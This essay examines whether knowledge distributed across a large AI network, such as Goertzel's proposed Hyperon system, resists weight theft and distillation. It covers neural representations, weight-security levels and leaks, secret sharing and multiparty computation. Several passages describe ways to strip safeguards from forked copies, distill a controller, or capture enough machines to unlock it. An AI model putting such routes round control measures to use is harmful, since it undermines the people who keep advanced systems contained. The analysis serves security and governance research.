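# Whether distributed knowledge in a large AI network resists copying and distillation into smaller models

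## What "distributed" and "copy" mean for a neural network

Building a leading general-purpose AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The finished model is a collection of numbers stored in computer files, which a thief can copy at very little cost. A competitor without access to the files can question the model over the internet and train a smaller one on its answers, which researchers call distillation.

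Some people argue that a large enough network is safe from copying and distillation because its knowledge is spread so widely that no part small enough to copy would be worth having. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, makes a version of this argument for a decentralised network that he and his colleagues are building. The argument depends on what "distributed" and "copy" mean, and people use both words for several different things.

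### Weights, tokens and logits

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer contains many simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by the strength of the connection it came along, then adds up the results. These strengths are called weights, or parameters. In symbols, a layer receives a list *a* and computes *g*(*Aa* + *b*), where *A* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of further learned numbers and *g* is a fixed rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero.

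Nobody writes the weights by hand. A developer starts with random ones, feeds in an example and compares the output with the right answer. A formula called the loss measures the size of the mistake. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for every weight, which is how fast the mistake would grow if that weight grew a little, and the training program moves each weight a small step the other way:

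new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

This procedure is called gradient descent, and developers repeat it over billions or trillions of examples, usually in two stages. Pre-training uses a huge, varied body of text and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the network with narrower data and rewards for good answers.

A model's weights hold what it has learned. Debates about openness in AI centre on weights for that reason, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models. Anyone may download the weights of these models. One of the largest is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

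A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, either a word or part of one. Given the text so far, the network produces one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. MiniMax-M2, another recent model, has a vocabulary of 200,064 tokens, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), so it produces that many logits at each step. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A customer of a commercial model usually sees only the resulting text.

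### Three senses of "distributed"

The network produces its answers in that loop by arithmetic, not by looking up facts in a table. If it can complete "The capital of France is", a natural question is which weights are responsible.

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the classic account of why a memory may have no single location in a network. In a local representation, one unit stands for one thing, such as a chimpanzee or an onion. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. To store a new item, the network changes a very large number of weights very slightly. The changes add up for that item and mostly cancel out for unrelated ones. Since each weight helps to re-create many patterns, no one can point to a single place where a given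 memory is stored. Distributed representations are also useful because a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will automatically generalize this to gorillas, since the patterns for the two apes overlap. A network can still have separate modules for different kinds of thing, with representations distributed only within each module.

Hinton and his co-authors also tested the effect of removing part of such a network. Their small simulation linked 20 written words to 20 meanings through a middle layer of 20 units, each of which was used for many words. After long training, it gave the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing one middle unit typically made several words slightly less reliable rather than deleting a single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word.

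They then added random noise to every connection of the middle units. Accuracy fell from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent, but retraining repaired the damage much faster than the network had first learned. Accuracy also improved on words they left out of the retraining, because retraining tended to remove the noise from every weight, and every weight helped store those words too. The network was tiny and the result is 40 years old, but it counts against the idea that spreading knowledge protects it, because a damaged copy can recover some of what it lost by retraining on the rest.

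Current language models seem to store facts largely in this spread-out way. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied two models of eight billion weights each as they completed sentences such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They replaced the network's internal numbers for the name, layer by layer, with those from a sentence about someone else. They were looking for a minimal set of layers, one where dropping any layer would lose the right answer. These sets averaged about six layers in one model and eight in the other, often with gaps between them. For roughly four facts in five, a second route through deeper layers also worked. It is unclear whether the models normally use that second route or use it only when the first is disrupted. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific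 Knowledge Bases*, found that the same fact draws on different subsets of weights depending on the task. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a similar overlap between skills when they tried to cut networks down to a single skill.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, however, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found many neurons in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, that were each tied to a single person or place. When they flipped the sign of one neuron's output and tripled it, a score for the model's recall of facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The same kind of interference selectively damaged recall for 131 of the 200 well-known names they tried. The effect was weaker in the six other models they tested. Yona and colleagues describe these neurons as access points, which would reconcile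 most of the findings, because one neuron may work like an index entry for Obama while the facts about him are stored across many layers.

Engineers use "distributed" in a different sense, for a model whose weights are stored across several machines, usually because no single chip has enough memory for them all. Each machine's portion is called a shard. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, for a model with 220 billion weights on the Aurora supercomputer. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and only a few of them run for each token. (DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also a mixture of experts and uses about 3 per cent of its weights per token.) The engineers divided the layers into eight stages across machines and, within each machine, split the experts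 among 12 processors. Training used 256 machines, but eight were enough to hold one complete model.

Splitting a model in this way does not change the knowledge in it. Someone who collects all the shards and puts them back in order has exactly the original model. Size does not prevent the weights from being shared either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company Mistral put a model with a trillion weights on a public download site in October 2026.

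Knowledge can also be spread across several models or agents that work together. ChatGPT is a modest example, since it combines several models of different sizes with web access and other software. Goertzel proposes a much more ambitious system that divides both knowledge and control among many machines and the agents that run on them. Finding that a fact is stored across six layers of one network does little to support his proposal, because all six layers are in the same file.

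### Three kinds of copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks copies of a network from strictest to loosest, according to whether they share the original's weights, its answers or only its level of skill.

Anyone who obtains the file has exactly the same weights. Someone who has only the network's answers cannot be sure of recovering those weights, because different weights can produce identical outputs. For example, in a network whose fixed rule replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and its bias (the constant added to its input) while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

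A copier without the weights file may try to reproduce the model's outputs instead. Fidelity is how often the copy gives the same output as the original, mistakes included. A copy that agrees with the original on every possible input is as good as the stolen file for anyone who only wants to run it. When agreement is only partial, the fidelity score depends on which inputs the tester chooses, and high scores are hard to reach. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which the copier had all the training data and settings, yet the best copy agreed with the original only 93.4 per cent of the time. By that standard, even a company that retrained its own model after losing the weights might well fail to copy it.

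The loosest standard is a capability match, which requires the copy to do the task about as well as the original. The copy may do better, and it need not repeat the original's errors. Distillation often aims only for this. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* describes early cases in which a much smaller model lost almost no accuracy.

Which standard matters depends on why someone is copying. A firm that wants to sell a rival service needs only the skill, but an attacker who wants to test attacks on a private copy before using them on the real system needs fidelity, because an attack that works on a faithful copy is more likely to work on the original.

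### Four weights, two memories

A network with just four weights shows how the two ideas differ. A question is a list of four numbers, and the network answers it by multiplying each number by its matching weight and adding the results. We want it to give 3 for the question (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and 1 for the question (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, where "/2" means every number in the list is halved.

All four weights start at zero. The network answers 0 to the first question, which is 3 too low, so gradient descent (with a learning rate of 1) adds three times the question to the weights, making them (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5). The network then answers 0 to the second question, which is 1 too low, so gradient descent adds the second question once, making the weights (2, 1, 2, 1). The first answer is still 3 because the two questions are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their matching numbers add up to zero.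 Hinton and colleagues noted that orthogonal patterns keep stored items from interfering with one another.

Each of the four weights now helps store both memories, so no single weight holds the 3. Setting the last weight to zero erases neither memory but makes both wrong, changing them to 2.5 and 1.5.

Although this knowledge is hard to locate in the weights, it is trivially easy to copy. A thief can copy both memories by copying the four numbers, without knowing which weight does what. Someone with no access to the weights can ask the two questions and write down the answers, 3 and 1.

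The same example can illustrate the other kinds of copy. The table adds a third question, (1, 0, 0, 0), that was not in the network's training data.

| Weights | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2, 1), the original | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 1, 2, 0), last weight erased | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| (3, 1, 1, 1), a different network | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (2.5, 0.5, 2.5, 0.5), a corrected network | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

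The network (3, 1, 1, 1) has perfect fidelity on the two trained questions but the wrong weights, which only the third question reveals. For the last row, suppose the true answer to the second question is 2 and the original gets it wrong. The corrected network then agrees with the original on only one of the two trained questions, but performs the task better.

Stealing only part of the network has less predictable results. A thief who gets only the first two weights, 2 and 1, and fills in zeros for the rest will get 1.5 and 0.5. Both answers are exactly half of what they should be because the second half of the network repeats the first, so doubling them restores both memories. A thief who gets the first and third weights will get 2 for both questions and cannot tell the memories apart. A thief with half of this network's weights can therefore recover everything or almost nothing, depending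 on which half it is.

The example makes the stranger's task easy, because there are only two memories and the stranger knows how to ask for both. A model with M2's vocabulary can receive more than 10⁵³ different ten-token prompts. Nobody can collect all the answers, so anyone copying the model has to train on a sample and hope that the copy behaves well on the rest.

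## The argument that a large network's intelligence cannot be carried away

Goertzel makes the argument most fully in two essays he published in 2026. He leads SingularityNET, which builds software for running AI across many independently owned computers. He wants the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, to run on such a network, with no central owner.

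Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, compares this plan with those of Anthropic, which wants to preserve the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and OpenAI, which wants the United States to stay ahead while defences improve. He argues that a pause can work only if inspectors can find the machines that train advanced AI, and he is designing his own system to run on ordinary hardware scattered around the world. But somebody could copy a piece of an open network, retrain it to remove the safeguards and run it alone. He calls a network's exposure to this its forkability, which is as high as it can be for open-weight models. He thinks the success of decentralised AI depends on how forkable it is.

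His first answer was what he calls a soft moat. A defector could copy the network's code but would lose its constantly updated model of the world, its marketplace of cooperating agents and its records of whom to trust. He admitted that a determined adversary, such as a state, might rebuild enough of this. He had the idea for the second essay, which adds a cryptographic lock, half a day after finishing the first.

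### Choosing the next step of reasoning

Hyperon, the system that Goertzel and his colleagues are building, combines neural networks with explicit logic. It stores its knowledge in the Atomspace, a web of linked statements that can be spread across many machines, and draws conclusions from those statements using rules that allow for uncertainty.

Computers apply rules of logic easily, but choosing which rule to apply, and to what, is much harder. Suppose someone asks the system whether a drug slows ageing in flies. It could look up the genes that the drug affects, borrow a result from mice or try to reconcile two conflicting studies, and each of these steps leads to further options. With ten options at every step, there are 10²⁰ possible chains of 20 steps, nearly all of them useless. Goertzel calls the component that chooses the next step "inference control" and considers it the most valuable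 part of the system.

He says nobody can write inference control down as a formula, so the system has to learn it. At first it reasons slowly and badly, then it looks for patterns in the chains of inference that worked and uses those patterns to guide the next round. Patterns from biology, finance and other subjects can then combine into general ones that apply to all of them. A copy that had learned from only one subject would be less capable.

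But learned patterns are data that a thief can copy. Goertzel therefore wants to split the general controller and the records it learned from by secret sharing, which makes each piece meaningless until enough pieces are combined. The machines holding the pieces would work out one step at a time using multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate something jointly without revealing their inputs. Each answer would be deliberately narrow: send this question to that machine, ask for a missing premise, merge two conclusions with these weights, or refuse the task. Because the cryptography is slow, most reasoning would stay outside it. Only the most dangerous kinds of task would need a large group of machines and a formal review.

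### Four premises

Written out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. The whole network can do things that no part small enough to steal can do. Goertzel calls this super-additivity.
2. The network can hold its most valuable part, the learned choice of the next reasoning step, in such a way that no machine ever stores all of it.
3. Training an imitation on the network's outputs is costly, because the thing to imitate keeps changing.
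4. The network improves faster than any fork of it.

Therefore, whatever an attacker can carry off stays below the level at which it is dangerous.

Goertzel also states the goal more formally. Take an attacker with a fixed budget and a time limit, and a set of dangerous tasks. The attacker might get hold of snapshots of the network's knowledge, its public code, records of past reasoning, a group of its machines or an imitation trained on its answers. The network's extractable capability is how well the best of these would do on the dangerous tasks. Call it *F*, for fork, and call the capability of the whole network *C*. Let θ be the level at which a detached system could contribute to a catastrophe. The goal is then

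*F* < θ < *C*

with *C* well above θ. The budget and the time limit matter a great deal, because almost any system is forkable by someone with unlimited money and a century to spend.

### A fork one tenth as capable

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. They imply that *F* is smaller than *C*, perhaps much smaller, but they do not establish where θ lies. Goertzel acknowledges that a large gap between the network and its forks is not enough to meet his goal, but he gives no reason to think that θ falls inside the gap.

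Goertzel himself raises the most difficult case for this argument. He imagines that a system one tenth as generally intelligent as the global network is enough for terrorists to make a bioweapon that kills most of humanity while they hide in a bunker for a month. If the network scores 1,000 on some scale, the stolen part scores 100 and making the weapon requires 50, then the stolen part is twice as capable as it needs to be, even though the network is ten times as capable as the stolen part. The network's greater capability may not help the defenders much either because, as Goertzel points out, the attacker needs only a temporary edge in one field, while the defenders have to detect and contain attacks in all of them.

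Growth can make this worse. Suppose the network's capability starts at 100, the largest part that anyone can steal always has a tenth of the network's capability, and the threshold is 50. The fork starts at a harmless 10. After the network's capability doubles three times, the network is at 800 and the fork is at 80, which is over the threshold even though the network is still ten times as capable. To keep the fork under 50, the stealable share would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 6, and then halve with every further doubling.

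There is also some reason to think the threshold is low. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, the podcaster Shapira asked whether a superintelligent AI could kill everybody, and Goertzel replied that subhuman AI could too. His example was a coding program connected to American military systems, where the danger comes more from access to weapons than from stolen intelligence. Still, his answer is hard to reconcile with the hope that only a planet-sized network would be above θ.

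A fork's general intelligence may be the wrong thing to measure. A part with a tenth of the network's overall ability could have most of the network's ability in biology, which might be all a weapon-maker wants. Goertzel expects the most dangerous tasks to draw on several fields at once. He suggests that such a task might require machines with biological, chemical, security and ethical knowledge to cooperate, on the principle that the group needed to think a thought should also be the group needed to unlock it. The machines with ethical knowledge don't fit this principle, because their role is to withhold permission. A thief who captured the other three groups would have all the expertise without that safeguard.

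Only experiments can locate θ. Researchers could give people models of increasing ability and record when those people first complete steps towards a weapon that they could not manage before. If fairly small models were enough, the argument would fail however good the cryptography was.

### How much a part can do alone

Super-additivity depends on how the network's reasoning uses its machines, so it cannot be established by counting the machines involved. A log might list ten equally active machines for one conclusion. The entropy of their participation, a standard measure of how evenly the work is spread, would then be log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten machines. But if nine of them only passed messages along, a thief could get the same conclusion from the tenth.

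For this reason Goertzel asks for essential laterality. A line of reasoning has essential laterality of at least *k* if hiding any set of fewer than *k* of its essential machines, or of the bodies of knowledge it draws on, makes it unlikely to reach the same conclusion. Taken literally, this means that when *k* is 2 or more, losing any single essential machine breaks the reasoning. Raising *k* further adds nothing, because losing more machines is unlikely to repair it. He probably means that a thief who has fewer than *k* of the essential machines cannot reproduce the conclusion.

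A network that keeps working when some machines drop out will also work for a thief who hasn't captured all of them. If ten machines are each online 99 per cent of the time, independently of one another, and the reasoning needs all ten, it will fail about one time in ten. If any seven are enough, it will fail only about twice in a million, but a thief will also need only seven.

Ordinary neural networks can tolerate the loss of parts well, as Hinton's small network did in 1986, which is nearly the opposite of essential laterality. Goertzel's argument requires a network whose abilities collapse when a part is missing and do not recover after retraining.

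Super-additivity can be tested. Researchers could give attackers a tenth of a working network, then a fifth, then a half, let them retrain each part, and measure its performance on tasks that matter. If performance stayed poor until the attackers had nearly the whole network, that would be evidence for super-additivity, at least in that network. If performance rose smoothly with the share taken, or a small part scored well, that would be strong evidence against it.

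Whether the network can hold its controller in pieces is more a question of engineering. Goertzel argues that if the controller and the records behind it exist only as secret shares, no single machine's memory ever contains a copy worth taking. An attacker would have to corrupt enough machines to form an authorised group, break the cryptography, exploit a leak in the software or imitate the controller from its behaviour. He acknowledges that the scheme could easily fail. A single debugging log containing the controller in readable form could ruin it, as could an attacker who posed as enough different participants to make up the required group alone.

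Another difficulty is that the controller learns by mining past reasoning for patterns, and he would run most of the logic and statistical mining unencrypted, for speed. A machine that finds a pattern in this way can keep it. At the very least, the step that merges patterns from many fields would have to be encrypted, and that could take much more computation than using the finished controller. The claim would be far more credible if somebody trained and ran a useful controller this way, at a tolerable speed, and let outsiders attack it. It would be hard to defend if a few colluding participants could piece the controller together.

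### Imitating a moving target

Someone who cannot take the controller can still distill it by watching what it does and training an imitation. Goertzel calls distillation "the real remaining attack" and says that multiparty computation does nothing to stop it. He measures the network's resistance by its budgeted distillation loss, which is the gap between the real controller and an imitation trained within a given budget. The network is safe from imitation only while that gap stays large for every budget an attacker might realistically have.

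For safety, the important gap between a model and its imitation is in capability, not in how closely the imitation matches the original. An imitation could choose different steps most of the time and still reason just as well, because several routes often lead to the same conclusion.

Elsewhere in the essay, Goertzel argues that protecting the network need not make it less intelligent, because designers can choose a strategy that is hard to steal from the many good ways of controlling inference. If they consider only strategies within some small margin ε of the best, they lose at most ε in capability. But he assumes that an ordinary, portable strategy is also within that margin. An attacker has little need to copy the protected strategy if one that fits on a few machines is nearly as good.

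The attacker would lack the long history of reasoning from which to learn the portable strategy. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to rebuild that history or to infer the strategy from the network's answers.

Goertzel would keep imitations out of date by making the controller depend on fresh information, such as which machines are available, which sources have recently contradicted each other and which participants have good reputations. But a decision that depends on changing information can still follow a fixed rule. A satnav's route changes each morning with the traffic, and a copy of the satnav with its own traffic feed would work just as well. Much of the information he lists matters only because strangers run the network, and an owner running a fork on their own machines would not need to work out whom to trust.

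An older imitation would fall behind, however, if the network learned new skills, such as solving problems it could not solve a month earlier. The imitation could still do everything it could do before, including any dangerous task it had already mastered.

Goertzel would also restrict what outsiders can ask and watch for suspicious patterns of questions. Experiments on distillation can show how much all of these measures achieve. The most useful ones would measure how many answers a student model needs before it matches its teacher on a hard task, and how fast the student's relative performance drops as developers keep improving the teacher. If matching takes an enormous number of answers and the student becomes outdated within weeks, the results would support the claim that imitation is costly. Students that are cheap to train and stay useful for a year would refute the claim for the kind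 of system tested.

### Whether forks can keep up

Goertzel uses the term lead-scaling for the question of whether a big network keeps extending its lead over breakaway copies as more people and machines join it. He expects it to, because more participants should mean a richer shared model of the world and faster improvement. Yet in the same essay he criticises OpenAI's wish to keep America in the lead, arguing that AI capabilities spread to everyone else within months, whoever is ahead. He explains the difference by saying that a company's lead depends on secrecy, which spies erode, while the network's would depend on participation. That is plausible, but the cryptographic lock in his second essay makes the network's lead depend partly on secrecy as well.

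The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a closely related question in a series of 2008 blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson argued that large communities generally beat small teams, because effective tools take thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among many builders and users. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose group demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and aimed to use its tools to build better tools. The group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

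Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind. He also thought extra minds were a poor substitute for better ones, since a chimpanzee's brain is a quarter of the size of a human's, but four chimpanzees do not equal one human. Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that when the two debated in person that year, the audience ended up split 33 to 32 in Hanson's favour.

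Goertzel's argument requires Hanson to be right about communities, but some of Goertzel's own expectations are closer to Yudkowsky's. He told Shapira that a human-level AGI could probably make itself ten to a hundred times more efficient just by rewriting its own software, and that he expects a massive jump in capability within six to 12 months of reaching human level. A fork that had reached that level could presumably do the same without the network's help, though it might never catch up with the network.

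Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether AI systems could easily share what they had learned. Yudkowsky thought they could not, because two AIs that each saw an apple for the first time would form separate concepts of it and build further ideas on those concepts, so their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. He wrote that systems with the same design might be able to share knowledge with a fair amount of work, but he found it very hard to imagine the many different designs of the day doing so.

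Hanson answered that new technologies usually appear in a wide variety of forms and then settle on standards. He expected commercial developers to try much harder than academic visionaries to make their systems compatible. He hoped that AI projects might share Cyc, a huge hand-built database of common-sense facts.

About 15 years later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sided with Yudkowsky on Cyc, which had made little progress, but with Hanson on sharing. AI developers had largely settled on one neural network design, the transformer. They routinely reused the internal representations of one network in another, and could sometimes blend two image generators by averaging their weights.

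Several commenters thought the post had this backwards. One objected that averaging requires models with a common starting point and a shared early stage of training, which rules out most pairs of large language models. Another said that two language models could hardly exchange knowledge except by one training on the other's outputs. That exception matters a great deal for theft, and a third commenter noted that hobbyists were already using this method to transfer knowledge and behaviour from OpenAI's GPT-4 to versions of LLaMA, a family of models from Meta.

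Goertzel's argument faces a problem whether learned content is hard or easy to transfer. If it is hard, thieves will struggle to use the pieces they steal, but the network's members will also struggle to pool what they learn, and pooling gives the network its advantage over its individual members. Hyperon gives its members a common programming language and a common format for knowledge, which should make pooling easier for both members and thieves. Hanson made a similar point in 2008, when he listed shared standards among the factors that let competitors keep up with a leader, because they help competitors understand and use whatever leaks out. Goertzel's encryption would let members use the controller without seeing it, which might allow sharing without making theft easier, provided that members cannot learn too much from the controller's answers.

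The historical record can test fairly directly whether a system's lead grows with participation. If the lag between a leading system and its imitators lengthened as the leading system gained users, that would support Goertzel's view, particularly if the imitators had similar amounts of computing power. If the lag stayed at a few months even as the number of users grew, that would suggest participation gives less of a lead than he hopes.

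### A design with little yet to steal

No one has tested the scheme at scale, and Goertzel's current agents lack the component it would protect. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes one of them, Max Botnick, which his team has been trying out on SingularityNET's internal chat server. It runs on ordinary language models with a thin layer of Hyperon's memory and logic on top. It does not yet have sophisticated inference control, which is one of several improvements planned for the next year or more. In an announcement from the ASI Alliance, which he also leads, Goertzel reported very fast versions of the Atomspace and of Hyperon's programming language, but said the framework still needed work.

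The lock would also not prevent misuse by insiders. Goertzel accepts that an authorised group could still ask the network a harmful question and get a harmful answer, so the network would need rules for screening and refusing tasks. Someone would have to write and enforce those rules, and Goertzel says the risk that a few powerful participants will capture the network's governance is an unsolved problem.

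Perhaps the most immediate weakness is that the network will not be fully protected early on, as Goertzel concedes. The protection comes from secret records of past reasoning, and a young network has hardly any. Nearly all of his work is open source, so a rival could take the code at that stage, leave out the safeguards and start accumulating its own records. The rival would begin only slightly behind, and the original network would still be too small to benefit much from the size that is supposed to keep it ahead.

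## Copying the weight file, and keeping it in pieces

A thief can copy a model's file without knowing which weights hold which facts. If each weight takes up one byte, a model with a trillion weights fills one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second would move the file in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. The transfer would take just as long if each fact were stored in a single neuron.

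Larger models take longer to copy, but not by enough to matter. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released all 2.8 trillion weights of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. At one byte per weight and the same speed, downloading them would take about 37 minutes.

The file's size does help defenders a little. In a report on securing model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) points out that such big files make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. If a company capped all traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights at 10 megabits a second, copying the terabyte would take nine days instead of 13 minutes. But this protection depends on the number of bytes, not on how the knowledge is arranged, so compressing the weights first would weaken it.

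The file is worth stealing because it replaces nearly everything else needed to develop the model. A rival training an equivalent model would need the data, the techniques and the computing power. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its layout, which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The owner can't later add safeguards to the stolen copy or switch it off.

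### Leaks and break-ins

RAND reported that at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had permanently leaked by 2024. It cited Meta's LLaMA, whose weights appeared online in March 2023, shortly after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. It also cited a Mistral model that reportedly came close to GPT-4's performance. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that leak in January 2024.

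*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarises the RAND report, which the company's chief executive co-wrote. The report describes 38 distinct ways of getting at weights and defines five levels of security against them. Level 1 can keep out amateurs, level 3 should stop organised criminals and disloyal employees, and level 5 is for a company that a nation state has made a top target. In a talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. She stressed that this was her own guess, since the companies do not publish their levels. If she is right, a determined government could probably take the weights of most leading models.

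A more recent case involved part of a model. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered a break-in on 6 October 2026. Later that month, attackers got into one of its cloud providers and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks at first found no unauthorised access to customers' models. It later said the attackers had reached incomplete model weights belonging to some customers, according to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the breach affected Cursor, Notion and Uber.

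The value of incomplete weights depends on what is missing. Many companies build their products by adjusting an open-weight model, and a thief who stole part of an adjusted model could try to fill the gaps with weights from the public original. If the owner had trained the model from scratch, the thief would have to retrain the missing part.

AI companies' knowledge of how to build models is also valuable, and it really is spread out. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found this knowledge much harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its knowledge is in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and an idea that took months to develop can leak in a conversation. Spreading an asset out gives a thief more places to look, as long as each place holds something usable. The researchers'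 main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. Several designs try to do something similar for weights by making each piece useless without the others.

### Splitting a secret number

Ordinary sharding does not achieve this, because each machine holds a readable part of the model that fits exactly with the rest. Secret sharing is much stricter. To split the number 7 among three machines, a program picks two random numbers, say 12 and −9, and then chooses the third so that all three add up to 7:

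12 + (−9) + 4 = 7

Somebody who steals the shares 12 and −9 knows they add up to 3, but the missing share could be any number, so the secret could be too. Real systems use numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. Every share is then equally likely to have any value, so its size gives no hint of the secret.

With this version, losing one share means losing the 7 for good. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a scheme that tolerates lost shares. The secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. For example, the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* has heights of 10, 13 and 16 at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, and each of three machines stores one of these points. Any two of the points determine the line, and therefore the 7. One point alone reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. A curve that takes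 three points to determine would require three machines, and so on.

Goertzel's network would need a scheme like Shamir's, since machines on an open network come and go.

### Calculating with hidden numbers

Multiparty computation lets the machines calculate with a secret number without putting it back together, and secret sharing would be of little use otherwise. Suppose the 7 is a secret weight and the network has to multiply it by a public input of 5. Each machine multiplies its own share by 5, which gives 60, −45 and 20. These add up to 35, the correct product, and no machine has held the 7 itself.

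Multiplying two secret numbers is harder, because no machine has all the shares of either one. A standard solution uses random numbers that the system prepares in advance. Let the secrets be *x* = 7 and *y* = 5. The machines also hold shares of two random masks, *u* = 3 and *v* = 11, and of their product, 33. They pool their shares to reveal only the differences *x* − *u* = 4 and *y* − *v* = −6, which give away nothing as long as the masks stay secret. Each machine can then work out its share of

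*xy* = *uv* + 4*v* − 6*u* + (4 × −6) = 33 + 44 − 18 − 24 = 35

The machines need fresh masks for each new calculation, so a large model uses an enormous number of them. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes a system called Chameleon that does nearly all the work of producing them before anyone asks a question. The paper argues that this approach should suit language models because most of their computation is multiplying large tables of numbers.

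Other steps are harder to do this way. An ordinary computer can easily replace every negative number with zero, but here the machines have to test whether a number is negative without revealing it to any of them, which usually takes several rounds of messages. *ENSI* (2025) identifies large multiplications and steps like this one as the main bottlenecks in homomorphic encryption, a related technique in which a computer works directly on encrypted numbers.

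### Five minutes a token

Running a whole language model this way is still extremely slow. PUMA, the first system to do it with a model of seven billion weights, used three parties and took about five minutes to produce each token, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services. At that rate, a 100-token answer, roughly a short paragraph, would take more than eight hours. PUMA was also designed for parties who follow the rules and only try to learn what they can from the messages they see. Protecting against parties who cheat generally makes such systems slower.

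The survey found that most tests still use models no larger than about the size of BERT, a language model from 2018, and that delays remain orders of magnitude longer than normal. Progress on these smaller models is steady. *FuseFSS* (2026) describes a two-server system that processed 128 tokens with BERT-large, which has roughly a third of a billion weights, in about a quarter less time than the best comparable system. The servers needed new keys for every run.

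Goertzel would need many more parties than two or three. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to five raised the delay from under a second to several seconds, even with small networks and no time spent sending messages between machines. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports a method that makes large groups more efficient. It cut total communication by a factor of 1.4 to 6.8, with larger savings as the number of parties grew, but this was for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that is far smaller than a modern language model.

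Much of this research also has a different aim, hiding a customer's question from the company that answers it. In the usual two-party arrangement, the company can still read all its weights, whereas Goertzel wants a network where nobody can read them all.

Because of these costs, Goertzel would put only the controller, a thin layer of his system, into multiparty computation. Public knowledge and each machine's private data would stay outside it, and a separate layer would handle audits and human review.

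Suppose instead that the controller were a language model with seven billion weights and needed ten tokens to state each decision. At PUMA's speed, each decision would take 50 minutes, and a chain of 20 decisions nearly 17 hours. If the controller were as small as the networks in *Federated Inference*, and each decision took about four seconds, the same chain would take 80 seconds plus network delays. A wait that short might be acceptable for a rare and dangerous task.

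So the scheme is practical today only if the controller is small, but a small controller may be easier to imitate, because simple rules generally take fewer examples to learn than complicated ones. The scheme also doesn't protect anything outside the protected layer. If the ordinary knowledge and reasoning programs provide most of the network's capability, a thief could take those and train a rough controller to go with them.

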